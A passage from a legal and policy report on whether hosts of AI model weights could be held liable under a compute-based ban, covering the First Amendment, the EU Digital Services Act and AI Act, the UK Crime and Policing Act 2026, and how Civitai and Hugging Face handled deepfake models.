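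The same essay argues that weights will almost never be human expression because no human writes them, which is also Henderson and Lemley's main argument against copyright in weights. The arguments against speech protection and against copyright therefore tend to go together, and a government that insisted a developer owned the copyright in its weights would find it harder to argue in another case that they weren't speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* asks whether the Copyright Office's approach to machine authorship could guide First Amendment law, which has not settled when to protect machine output.

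Other writers think AI deserves protection because of the people who make and use it. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court majority treated social media companies' choices about users' posts as protected editorial judgment. Paradis (2024) also starts from *Moody* and considers the questions urgent for large language models. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), a submission to a US government consultation on open models, holds that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of such models.

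Bartholdi also relies on Americans' right to receive information, whatever its source. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue instead, in *Intentionally Unintentional*, that models have no intentions, so their output isn't speech and users can't have a speech right to receive it. Salib, writing in the Washington University Law Review, agrees that the output isn't protected speech, but compares rules on AI to rules on loudspeakers. The First Amendment still applies, though less strictly, when the government regulates a tool that helps people speak or listen.

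The most serious claim against a treaty is that users have a right to run the models. Rozenshtein accepts that people may have such a right, just as the government couldn't ban a video game on the ground that its object code isn't speech. He answers that most people use closed models or run models in the cloud, so they don't need the weights. That answer supports a rule against publishing weights, but it is weaker if a treaty also forbids cloud companies to run the model, although users would still have every model below the treaty's limit. He also accepts that someone might publish weights as a political protest, but thinks the government would still win if its interest was important and unrelated to suppressing speech.

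### What the Supreme Court decided about TikTok

If the First Amendment gives weights some protection, whether a ban survives depends on how strictly a court examines it. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Content-neutral laws get intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

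A compute limit would be relatively easy to defend under the First Amendment, because it applies to a model regardless of what the model writes. A ban on models that can explain how to make a pathogen would be easier to challenge as a restriction on content, as would a ban on Chinese models if officials justified it by citing propaganda.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a national security law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. App stores and hosting companies that kept serving the app faced heavy penalties. TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the law violated their First Amendment rights.

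The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok sale-or-ban law in an unsigned opinion. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and found the law content-neutral because Congress was concerned about a foreign adversary's control of the app, not about any particular message. The government's interest was in stopping China from collecting data on Americans. *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Sale-or-Ban Law* (McAllister and Jin, 2025) explains that TikTok had more than 170 million US users and that Chinese law requires ByteDance to help the country's intelligence services. The Court gave substantial weight to Congress's predictions about the danger and did not require it to use the least restrictive option.

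Congress had also worried that China could secretly change what TikTok showed people. That concern has more to do with content than the concern about data collection does, and the Court avoided it by finding that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but thought it would survive even strict scrutiny. Justice Sotomayor would have held that the First Amendment applied, which the Court only assumed.

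The Court stressed that its holding was narrow. It upheld the law "as applied to petitioners", in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok* (2025), and left open how it would treat other apps. The government could not simply reuse its argument in a case about model weights. A downloaded model can run on a machine with no internet connection, where it sends no data to China or anywhere else. TikTok could also have kept operating under a new owner, but selling a banned model would not reduce the computing used to make it.

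The government would therefore need evidence of a different danger, such as attacks on infrastructure or help with biological weapons. Preventing these is clearly an important interest. A host would reply that compute is a crude measure of danger, because some models above the limit are harmless and some below it are dangerous. That objection would be stronger under strict scrutiny. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government could cite *TikTok* as precedent that courts defer to Congress's predictions about national security and that a law can restrict distribution through intermediaries.

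### Two versions of the crime

If Congress made it a crime to host weights while knowing that they came from a training run above the limit, Section 230 would not block a prosecution. The intent requirement in *Cox* applies to contributory copyright infringement, so Congress could require only knowledge for this crime. If a court found that weights were speech, or a tool for speech, the government would probably win under intermediate scrutiny, provided it could show a serious danger.

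Prosecutors would have difficulty proving that a host knew a file was banned. A repository doesn't usually know how much computing someone used to train a model, and an uploader could lie about it. A regulator could partly solve this by sending the host a notice that identifies the file and sets out the evidence. A host that kept the file online after that would have trouble claiming ignorance, at least for an exact copy. If weights are speech, judges would probably expect the uploader to have a quick way to contest the regulator's finding, as the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

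If Congress punished hosts whether or not they knew they were hosting banned weights, the main obstacle would be *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it an offense to keep an obscene book in a shop that sold books, even if the owner didn't know what was in it. The Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction, although obscenity has no constitutional protection. It reasoned that a bookseller who risked prosecution for any book would stock only those he had inspected, and customers would lose access to lawful books as well. The Court did not decide exactly how much a bookseller must know to be convicted.

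The argument fits a model repository closely. Hugging Face could not investigate how users trained every model it stores, so it would probably keep models from well-known developers and delete many from hobbyists and small laboratories. Under *Smith*, a host could object to liability on this ground even if the banned weights themselves had no First Amendment protection.

But the objection depends on whether the First Amendment protects the lawful models. The Court in *Smith* distinguished books from food and drugs, where the law can punish a seller who doesn't know that the goods are bad. If Rozenshtein is right and weights are mostly instructions to a machine, a repository that deletes lawful models out of caution is more like a grocer who throws out good food than a bookseller who removes lawful books. If Salib's approach to AI tools is right, the loss of those models would raise a First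 Amendment problem, and a strict-liability crime would be constitutionally doubtful. Whether weights are protected therefore matters much more for a strict-liability crime than for one that requires knowledge.

Judges might avoid the constitutional question by reading a knowledge requirement into the statute. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court read a federal child pornography law as requiring knowledge that a performer was a minor, partly because it doubted that the law would otherwise be constitutional. Congress would have to state very clearly that it wanted to punish hosts that unknowingly stored banned weights, and doing so would invite a constitutional challenge.

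A duty to remove weights after notice would carry less legal risk. Congress imposed this kind of duty in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a valid request. A regulator would have to find copies of the banned weights and notify their hosts, and a host that received no notice would have no legal reason to look for them.

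## What must a host do under the EU Digital Services Act when told that a model is illegal?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022 and fully applicable since February 2024, lets anyone report a file to a company that hosts it for people in the EU, whatever law the file allegedly breaks. A regulator that found banned weights on Hugging Face could therefore report them without owning a copyright or relying on the developer's. Hugging Face would have to consider the complaint, make a decision and explain it.

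The DSA sets a procedure for handling complaints and exempts hosts from liability under other laws, but it does not make any file illegal. A model is illegal only if another law forbids it, and as of late 2026 no EU law forbids distributing weights based on the compute used to train them.

### What counts as illegal content

The text of the Act published by the Council of the EU defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, either in itself or in relation to an activity. The form of the information doesn't matter, so a European court would have little need for the American argument about whether weights are speech. The recitals, explanatory notes at the start of the regulation, give examples such as terrorist material, counterfeit goods and the illegal sale of live animals. An eyewitness video of a crime is not illegal content unless publishing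 the video is itself against the law.

Like that video, a model that could help someone commit a crime is illegal content only if a law forbids distributing it. A treaty that obliged governments to pass such a law would probably not make the model illegal content until they had passed it.

One country's ban could be enough to support a complaint, because the Digital Services Act's definition of illegal content includes content that violates national law. But the national law must itself comply with EU law, and a host could argue that a national ban on models does not. The preamble to the EU's AI Act states that member states may not restrict AI systems unless the Act authorizes them to. A ban in EU law would avoid this objection.

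### When a host is exempt from liability

Articles 4 to 6 of the DSA protect three kinds of intermediary, much as section 512 does in the United States:

- Under Article 4, a company that only transmits data or provides network access is exempt if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it or alter the content. Access providers and domain name resolvers usually fall into this group.
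- Under Article 5, a CDN or other caching service must remove its copy once it knows that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered its removal.
- Under Article 6, a host is exempt as long as it doesn't know that a user's file is illegal. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the file or block access to it. If someone sues for damages, the host can also lose the exemption by being aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

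These exemptions apply to every type of liability and illegal content. Unlike Section 230, which doesn't block federal prosecutions, Article 6 protects a host even against a criminal charge. A member state therefore couldn't punish a host for storing banned weights that the host knew nothing about. Holding hosts strictly liable would require the EU to change the rule.

A host keeps the exemption even if it knows in general that some users upload illegal files. Indexing uploads, offering a search function or recommending items to users doesn't count as knowledge of a particular file. American appeals courts, by contrast, disagree about how recommendations affect immunity. A host loses the EU exemption if it takes an active role that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it, or if it deliberately helps users break the law. The exemption doesn't cover models the host publishes itself.

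Losing the exemption doesn't make a host liable. According to the recitals, the DSA sets out only when an intermediary cannot be liable, and other laws decide when it is. If a law banned uploading certain weights but did not mention hosts, a repository could ignore a valid complaint without being liable, unless national rules on assisting an offense applied to it. A compute ban would need one provision that made distribution illegal and another that penalized a host for knowingly continuing to store the file.

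### No duty to search

Article 8 bars authorities from imposing a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. A host may search voluntarily, and under Article 7 it doesn't lose its exemption merely because it searched in good faith. But as under section 512, a host that finds a banned file this way has to act.

Courts can still require monitoring in a specific case. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), which concerned a defamatory post about an Austrian politician, the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts could order Facebook to remove identical posts and posts with an equivalent meaning, provided Facebook did not have to assess each one independently. The Court was applying an older directive with the same ban on general monitoring. On the same reasoning, a court could probably order a repository to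 keep out exact copies of a banned model. Quantized or further-trained versions would be harder to include, because the repository might have to investigate where each one came from.

EU copyright law imposes a broader duty. Under a 2019 directive, sites that share large amounts of users' uploads must make best efforts to keep out works that rightsholders have identified, and the Court of Justice upheld this rule in 2022. The directive excludes platforms for developing and sharing open-source software, so it may not apply to model repositories. Still, the directive shows that EU lawmakers could require hosts to prevent banned weights from being uploaded again without abandoning Article 8.

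### Which duties would apply to Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores models and publishes them at its users' request, which makes it an "online platform", a type of host with extra duties. Requiring people to log in doesn't change this if the site admits everyone automatically. If a repository is private, or the uploader decides by hand who may download a model, the model isn't available to the public in the DSA's sense, and Hugging Face has only an ordinary host's duties for it.

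| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Accept complaints, decide on them and give reasons for restrictions (Articles 16 and 17) | Every host, including the smallest |
| Report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety (Article 18) | Every host, including the smallest |
| Publish a yearly report on moderation (Article 15) | Intermediaries that are not small |
| Hear appeals, prioritize trusted flaggers and suspend repeat offenders (Articles 20 to 23) | Online platforms that are not small |
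| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and pay for a yearly audit (Articles 34 to 37) | Platforms that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

A company is small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The EU's test also counts linked companies, so Hugging Face couldn't count as small under Nvidia's ownership. A site run by a few hobbyists could qualify, and it would then have to answer complaints about a banned model but not offer an appeal or deal with an expert body's complaints first.

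Hugging Face is probably below the 45 million threshold, since Nvidia counted about 18 million users worldwide. However, the count for the threshold includes anyone who views hosted material, and many people may do so without an account. If the Commission did designate Hugging Face, the company would have to assess each year whether its service spread illegal content or threatened public security. In a crisis, the Commission could also require it to take measures for up to three months, although Hugging Face would choose the measures. Repositories below the threshold would have no such obligations.

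National authorities can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking its duties under the DSA, and the Commission can impose similar fines on the platforms it has designated. These fines are for procedural failures. The Commission's first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading account badges, an inadequate advertising archive and researchers' access to data. A host that carefully considered a complaint but wrongly rejected it would not necessarily be fined, though it might lose its exemption from liability.

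### What happens to one complaint

Suppose the EU has banned weights trained above a compute limit and made it an offense for a host to knowingly keep them online. A public laboratory in Spain finds a quantized copy of a banned model on Hugging Face. A student in Poland uploaded it.

The laboratory fills in Hugging Face's online form, which must let it explain why the file is illegal, give the file's exact address, provide a name and email address, and confirm that it believes the complaint is accurate. Unlike a US copyright notice, the form requires no oath. One complaint can list several files. Hugging Face must confirm receipt without undue delay.

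Hugging Face then has to work out whether the file is illegal. Under Article 16(3), a complaint gives a host knowledge only if a diligent host could identify the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". If the laboratory cites an official list of banned models, and the student describes the file as a compressed version of a model on that list, the illegality is fairly obvious. If the laboratory has only inferred from test scores that the model used too much compute, Hugging Face would have to investigate, and the complaint alone probably wouldn't end its exemption.

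The laboratory might have its complaint handled faster if it were a trusted flagger, a body that a national regulator has approved for its expertise, accuracy and independence from platforms. Public bodies can apply, and the recitals mention police units that report terrorist content. Hugging Face would have to give the laboratory's complaints priority, but it could still reject them.

The DSA requires hosts to decide in a "timely" manner but sets no deadline in hours or days. Hosts can be expected to act without delay when there is a threat to life. A fixed limit, like the 48 hours in the US Take It Down Act, would need a separate rule.

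If Hugging Face deletes the model, it must tell the laboratory what it decided and send the student a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts and legal ground for the decision, whether Hugging Face used automated tools, and how to appeal. Hugging Face must also submit the statement, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission runs. Regulators could use the database to see how often platforms remove models and why.

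The student has at least six months to appeal to Hugging Face free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, which cannot rest on software alone. If Hugging Face rejects the appeal, the student can go to a certified dispute settlement body, which normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decision isn't binding, but Hugging Face must pay the fees if the student wins. The student can also go to court at any time.

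The file can stay offline during the appeal, and a European platform has to restore it only if the appeal shows that the removal was wrong. In the US, a counter-notice would usually bring the file back within weeks. If Hugging Face had left the model online, the laboratory could also have used the European procedure to challenge that decision. Both differences make the European procedure more useful than the American one to a government trying to keep banned weights off major sites.

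### When an authority issues an order

A regulator might prefer to order Hugging Face to delete the model. Article 9 sets out what such an order must contain, including its legal basis, why the file is illegal, where the file is located and how to challenge the order. The power to issue the order has to come from a separate EU or national law, and a host can receive an order under such a law even if it is exempt from liability.

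Article 9 obliges the host only to tell the authority whether and when it complied, and to inform the user. The penalty for refusing to comply has to come from the law on which the order is based.

An order based on one country's law should also, in principle, apply only in that country. For example, Hugging Face could comply with a Spanish order by blocking downloads in Spain and leaving the model available in Poland. Authorities can order action in more countries when the model is illegal directly under EU law, which is another reason to adopt a compute ban at EU level.

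### Berlin's complaint about DeepSeek

A German regulator has already used Article 16 against an AI product. In May 2025, Berlin's data protection office asked DeepSeek to either withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the EU's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek, which has no office in the EU, did not comply. On June 27, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content.

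The commissioner, Meike Kamp, relied on Article 46(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires safeguards for personal data sent to countries whose protections the EU has not recognized as adequate. She argued that Chinese authorities had extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek had not given her convincing evidence that German users' data was protected. She coordinated the action with regulators in three other German states. Her office expected Apple and Google to review the complaint promptly and decide whether to block the apps, but did not order them to do so.

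The apps were still available in August, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Google said it did not intend to remove the DeepSeek app, and Berlin's regulator said Apple had not responded. Pulse-Z is a minor website, so its report is weaker evidence than the commissioner's own account of the complaint. If the report is accurate, Apple may have breached its duty to tell the complainant its decision without undue delay.

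Google's refusal would be easier to defend. Whether data transfers to China are lawful is a difficult legal question, so Google could argue that the complaint didn't give it knowledge of illegality under Article 16(3). Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warned that using Article 16 this way could make Apple and Google judges of complex privacy disputes, and that non-binding notices might lead to an app being treated as "illegal" in one country and acceptable in another.

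The commissioner used a notice because her GDPR powers applied mainly to DeepSeek, which was processing the data, rather than to the app stores. A regulator enforcing a compute ban could avoid much of Google's objection by publishing a list of banned models, since the host would then have to identify a file rather than resolve a legal dispute. The regulator would still need the power to compel hosts to act.

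Kamp's complaint did not concern DeepSeek's weights. Her argument about data transfers would not have worked against a repository hosting them, because a model running on the user's own machine sends no data to DeepSeek.

### Does the AI Act cover the host?

Gorwa and Veale described model repositories as operating in "a sort of regulatory vacuum" in January 2024, before the DSA applied in full and before the EU had adopted the AI Act. Rules on content moderation usually weigh free expression against the harm a particular post might do. But a generative model can produce harmful material indefinitely, and someone who wants to misuse a model may start with a general-purpose one that nobody designed for harm.

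Their criticism of platform law is now only partly right. The DSA's definitions cover a repository and any file in it, so hosts have clear rules for handling complaints. But the possibility of misuse does not make a general-purpose model illegal content if it was lawful when uploaded. The EU has since closed part of this gap by banning AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

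The gap in AI law is larger because the AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, according to Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*. Hugging Face is therefore not the provider of a Qwen model that Alibaba uploads. The list of "operators" in Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* includes importers, distributors and other businesses, but not hosts. A distributor supplies AI *systems*, which the Act distinguishes from bare models that lack a user interface or other components.

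Article 2(5) of the AI Act also preserves the DSA's liability exemptions, according to the copy kept by ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI policy. Even if a court found that the AI Act imposed some duty on repositories, a host could still rely on Article 6 of the DSA as a defense against liability for a user's file.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and its provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks. Exceeding this threshold doesn't make the model unlawful.

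The Commission can go further against an individual model by asking its provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can first test the model and open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. These powers have applied since August 2, 2026. Article 93 calls the measure a "request", but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

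Such a request would not bind Hugging Face if another company had developed the model. If the Commission asked Alibaba to withdraw a Qwen model, Alibaba would have to delete its own copy from Hugging Face, but Article 93 would not require Hugging Face to delete copies that other users had uploaded.

The DSA might help if Alibaba refused the Commission's request. Alibaba's upload would then arguably be illegal content, because keeping the model available would breach a measure under EU law. Anyone could report it to Hugging Face, much as Kamp reported DeepSeek's apps. Hugging Face might remove the file to avoid trouble, but the complainant would still have to identify a law that made the host liable for keeping it. The argument would be weaker for a copy in a student's account, because the Commission did not address its request to the student.

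A person who modifies a model can become its provider, which would bring some derivative models within Article 93. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Further training that used 10^24 operations on a model originally trained with 3 × 10^25 would use about 3%, far below that threshold. Quantizing the model would use even less.

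In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a broader test that combines a compute threshold with an assessment of whether a change to a model adds or increases risk. Under their test, a user who removed a model's safeguards with little compute might count as a provider. The Commission could then ask that user to withdraw the altered model, but it would have to find and contact the uploader of each altered model, and the repository would still not be the provider.

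## Which laws already punish hosting a kind of model file?

Criminal laws on sexual deepfakes mostly concern the images. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, reports that South Korea can imprison people for up to seven years for creating a sexual deepfake and up to three for possessing or watching one. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) goes further and makes it a crime to supply the software that produces such images. It is the closest existing law to a ban on hosting weights, because its definitions cover model files and it sets out what a company storing one must do.

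### An offense that covers the file itself

Realistic AI-generated indecent images of children were already illegal in Britain, but the models used to make them were still lawful. According to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a 1994 amendment extended the law on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs", which look like photographs however they were made, so prosecutors can use it against realistic AI output. A Home Office factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who train off-the-shelf image models further on abuse images, or on pictures of one particular child, and then sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports such material, found an anonymous web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

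Section 72 makes it an offense in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. "Thing" includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service". Weights are information in electronic form, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether a model is a program. The offense also covers things that only facilitate the creation of such images. This matters because many shared files are small add-ons that change what a general model produces but can't produce anything alone.

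The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine or both. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offenses in Northern Ireland and Scotland.

Defendants charged with possession or supply have a defense if they prove that they didn't know, and had no cause to suspect, what the file was. People who received the file without asking for it also have a defense to a possession charge if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Separate defenses cover police work, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, and ministers can permit other organizations to hold such models for testing.

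The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marked section 72 as not in force as of August 25, 2026. The section takes effect only when the Secretary of State makes regulations, and the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities decide separately when to start their versions. Ministers are starting the Act in stages. Regulations of September 2 brought its anti-social behavior measures into force on October 26, according to Mondaq's *Crime And Police Act 2026* (2026), and section 72 could be started the same way.

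### When the host commits the offense

Section 72 exempts "internet service providers", a term that covers anyone who offers a service over the internet. Without this exemption, a model repository would risk prosecution for every abuse tool on its site, and would have to prove each time that it had no cause to suspect.

If a user uploads an add-on trained on pictures of a real victim, that user commits the offense, and so does anyone who downloads the file knowing what it is. The repository is exempt if it didn't know what the file was when the user provided it and promptly removes the file or blocks access once it finds out. Separate exemptions cover the CDN and the access provider, on terms much like those in section 512 and the Digital Services Act.

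The exemption for hosts is generous because it omits the words "cause to suspect". A host with good reason to suspect a file stays exempt until it actually knows what the file is, while an ordinary person with the same suspicion would have no defense. This gives hosts a reason not to look closely. Section 72 also leaves open whether a complaint counts as knowledge, and it sets no deadline in hours. A CDN operator could even know what a file is and keep serving it, as long as the original stayed up and no authority had intervened.

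The exemption applies only to files from users who are not acting under the host's authority or control, so it does not protect a company that uploads such a model to its own site.

Directors, managers and similar officers are also guilty, and can go to prison, if their company commits the offense with their consent or connivance. Section 250 of the Act makes a company guilty of any UK crime that a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority. Mondaq's *The UK Crime And Policing Act 2026* explains that heads of legal, technology or compliance can count as senior managers even if they don't sit on the board, and that having reasonable procedures for preventing crime is not a defense for the company. The rule has applied since June 29, 2026, and can cover foreign companies whose senior managers are exposed to UK criminal law.

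Once section 72 takes effect, a compliance chief who reads and understands a report about an abuse model but leaves the file online could expose both themselves and the company to prosecution. This threatens the compliance chief more personally than the Digital Services Act does, because that law's fines fall on the company.

### Tools for fake intimate images

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* deals with "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake intimate one. It is already in force.

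| | Section 72 | Section 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Tools for child sexual abuse images | Tools for fake intimate images of a person |
| Is possession alone an offense? | Yes | No |
| Test | Did someone make or adapt the thing for that use? | Would a reasonable person consider that the defendant made or supplied it for that use? |
| Main defense | The defendant didn't know and had no cause to suspect | The defendant took all reasonable steps to prevent use without the subject's consent |
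| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| Host's duty | Remove promptly on knowing | Remove promptly on knowing |
| Status | Not in force on August 25, 2026 | In force since June 29, 2026 |

Under section 99, a court looks at how the defendant supplied the tool as well as what it can do. Two websites could offer identical weights, one as a general image editor and the other as a way to undress classmates in photos, and probably only the second would commit the offense. A repository's category names, example pictures and search tags could be evidence of how it supplied the weights.

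The "reasonable steps" defense is easier for an app's operator to use than for someone who publishes weights. The operator can refuse requests, block uploads and close accounts. A publisher can take precautions only before release, such as leaving nude pictures out of the training data, because users can remove safeguards after downloading the weights. It is unclear how much a court would expect of a publisher. The offense is a few months old, and police have had guidance on it only since October 15, 2026, when they received the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

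The government tabled the clause on February 23, 2026, according to a memorandum by the Home Office and Ministry of Justice (2026). The Act received Royal Assent on April 29, and the law was in force about four months after the clause was tabled. This was quick partly because Parliament already had a suitable bill under way. Parliament used almost the same wording for the host exemptions in both sections, and as a matter of drafting it could use that wording again for weights trained above a compute limit.

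### The EU ban binds whoever supplies the system

The EU instead added AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, with effect from December 2, 2026. The prohibitions apply to placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service and using it, even if the system has an open-source license. A company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

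A company that sells a nudification app to Europeans is plainly covered, as is a business that uses one. Hugging Face almost certainly isn't covered when it stores a general image model that another company uploaded, because the file is a model, not a system, and Hugging Face isn't its provider. Even if a regulator treated a general image generator with poor safeguards as a banned system, the developer or the company offering the service would be responsible.

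Repositories face more legal risk from the small applications that users build and run on their servers. An app that undresses people in photographs is a system, and once someone reports it, the repository has to deal with it as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. If the repository built the app itself, it could be the provider. A user who uploaded only the weights could argue that they hadn't supplied a system. British prosecutors wouldn't face that argument, because "information in electronic form" covers the weights with or without an app.

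### The Take It Down Act stops at the image

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The person shown, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, identify the image, state a good-faith belief that it is non-consensual and give contact details. Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these removal duties. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith isn't liable for the mistake.

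Model weights are not an image of anybody, so none of this applies to them. If a user posted a nudification model on Hugging Face with a sample picture of a real woman, she could have the picture removed within two days, but the model could stay. She would have to send another request for each new image people made with the model and posted elsewhere.

Besides its offenses against tools, the UK has an image rule of this kind. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a 48-hour takedown duty for intimate images and personal criminal liability for failing to comply. In November 2026, Ofcom (2026) proposed industry codes to put the deadline into practice. It was also checking whether sites use hash matching, which compares a short code computed from each upload with the codes of known illegal images.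 It had opened two investigations into companies it suspected of falling short.

A 48-hour deadline is workable for images because the complainant knows that she is the woman in the picture and that she didn't consent, which is what makes the image unlawful. The platform can usually act on her word. Nobody who finds a model file online has comparable knowledge of how much compute was used to make it.

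### What a compute ban could borrow

A legislature could reuse much of the British drafting directly. It could criminalize supplying weights that came from training above the limit, define those weights as information in electronic form, and copy the exemptions for access providers, CDNs and hosts, along with the provisions on managers. The test of what makes a file illegal would be harder to replace.

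British courts will ask what someone made or adapted a model to do. Prosecutors can show this with the pictures used to train it, the name the seller gave it, the advertisement and the images it produces. A compute ban would depend on how many operations the developer's chips performed, which the finished file doesn't record. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and the same design trained on ten times as much text would take 6.3 × 10^25. A limit of 10^25 would ban only the second model, although the two files have the same number of weights and take up the same space on a disk.

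The evidence is in the records of the developer or of whoever supplied the chips and electricity. A duty to "remove promptly on knowing" would have little effect until a regulator had named the model, and the same is true of an American crime of knowingly hosting banned weights.

A ban on certain models would need a separate rule for altered versions. Under section 72, a court can judge each file by its own purpose, so a person who turns a lawful model into an abuse tool creates a new illegal file. A quantized copy of a banned model has no illegal purpose and takes almost no compute to make, so the law would have to explicitly ban versions derived from banned models.

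The offense of possession would be awkward to copy in a law on powerful open models, because many people may have downloaded one while it was lawful. Almost nobody acquires an abuse-image generator innocently, and section 72 protects the few who do. People who downloaded an open model would know what they had, and they asked for it and kept it, so the defense for unsolicited files wouldn't help them. A new law would need to either give them time to delete their copies or punish only further supply.

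The two kinds of ban also have different opponents. The Home Office could promise that section 72 "will not criminalise AI developers" because it targets people who turn general models into abuse tools and leaves the general models on sale, so no respectable company loses a product. A compute limit would affect general models and the companies that train them, and it would remove files that many people would find useful for ordinary work. Hosts that willingly delete an abuse tool on slight evidence may well ask for a formal order before deleting one of the most popular models on their site.

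## How do hosts behave when removal is voluntary, and when the penalty is severe?

No host is known to have received an order to remove a model because of the compute used to train it. The closest evidence comes from hosts' decisions to remove or keep models under their own content rules, and from laws that threatened companies with heavy penalties for carrying someone else's app, code or advertisements.

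### Removal under a site's own rules

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a large YouTube audience, released GPT-4chan, an existing open model that he had trained further on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum known for racist abuse. He let automated accounts post the model's output on the same board, then put the weights on Hugging Face. The company first switched off the feature that let visitors try the model on its page and soon afterwards blocked downloads, though no law required either step. People had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times.

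GPT-4chan was an easy case for a moderator because one named person had uploaded one model, and many AI researchers were publicly condemning him for it. Civitai, the image-model site, had a much larger problem with models of real people. Most of these are add-ons that reproduce a particular person's face and body. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of Civitai and Hugging Face, identified almost 35,000 such models, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most of the models were on Civitai.

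Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The processors didn't want to be associated with sexual images made without the consent of the people shown. University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models.

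Civitai had given uploaders a short grace period before the deletions, and some of its users organized to save the files. They uploaded copies to Hugging Face in batches under generic names, so that a search for a celebrity would find nothing, and a separate website listed which copy was which. When 404 Media's reporter checked the Zurich researchers' list against that website, he found over 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. About a tenth of what Civitai had deleted was therefore available again on one site within about two months. The real share may have been higher, since the reporter could find only the copies that the volunteers had recorded.

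The Zurich list included a hash for each deleted file, so Hugging Face could have searched for exact copies. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and the models were still up more than a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer also found dozens of models on the site that uploaders had explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. One produced a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Hugging Face's content policy forbade sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors, but it did not ban models of real people as such.

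Hugging Face's head of communications told Transformer that its team was always working to identify such content, and asked for reports of any more. Transformer sent a list of addresses. By July 24, 2025, Hugging Face had removed some but not all of the models on the list, and had not banned the few users who had uploaded most of them.

Civitai risked losing its ability to accept payments, whereas Hugging Face risked embarrassment and responded to the particular files a journalist pointed out. A regulator who sent Hugging Face a list of banned weights, but had no legal power to enforce it, might get a similar response.

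### What AI Forensics measured in July 2026

A year later AI Forensics, a technology watchdog, examined Spaces, the apps that users build and run on Hugging Face's servers. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes three tests.

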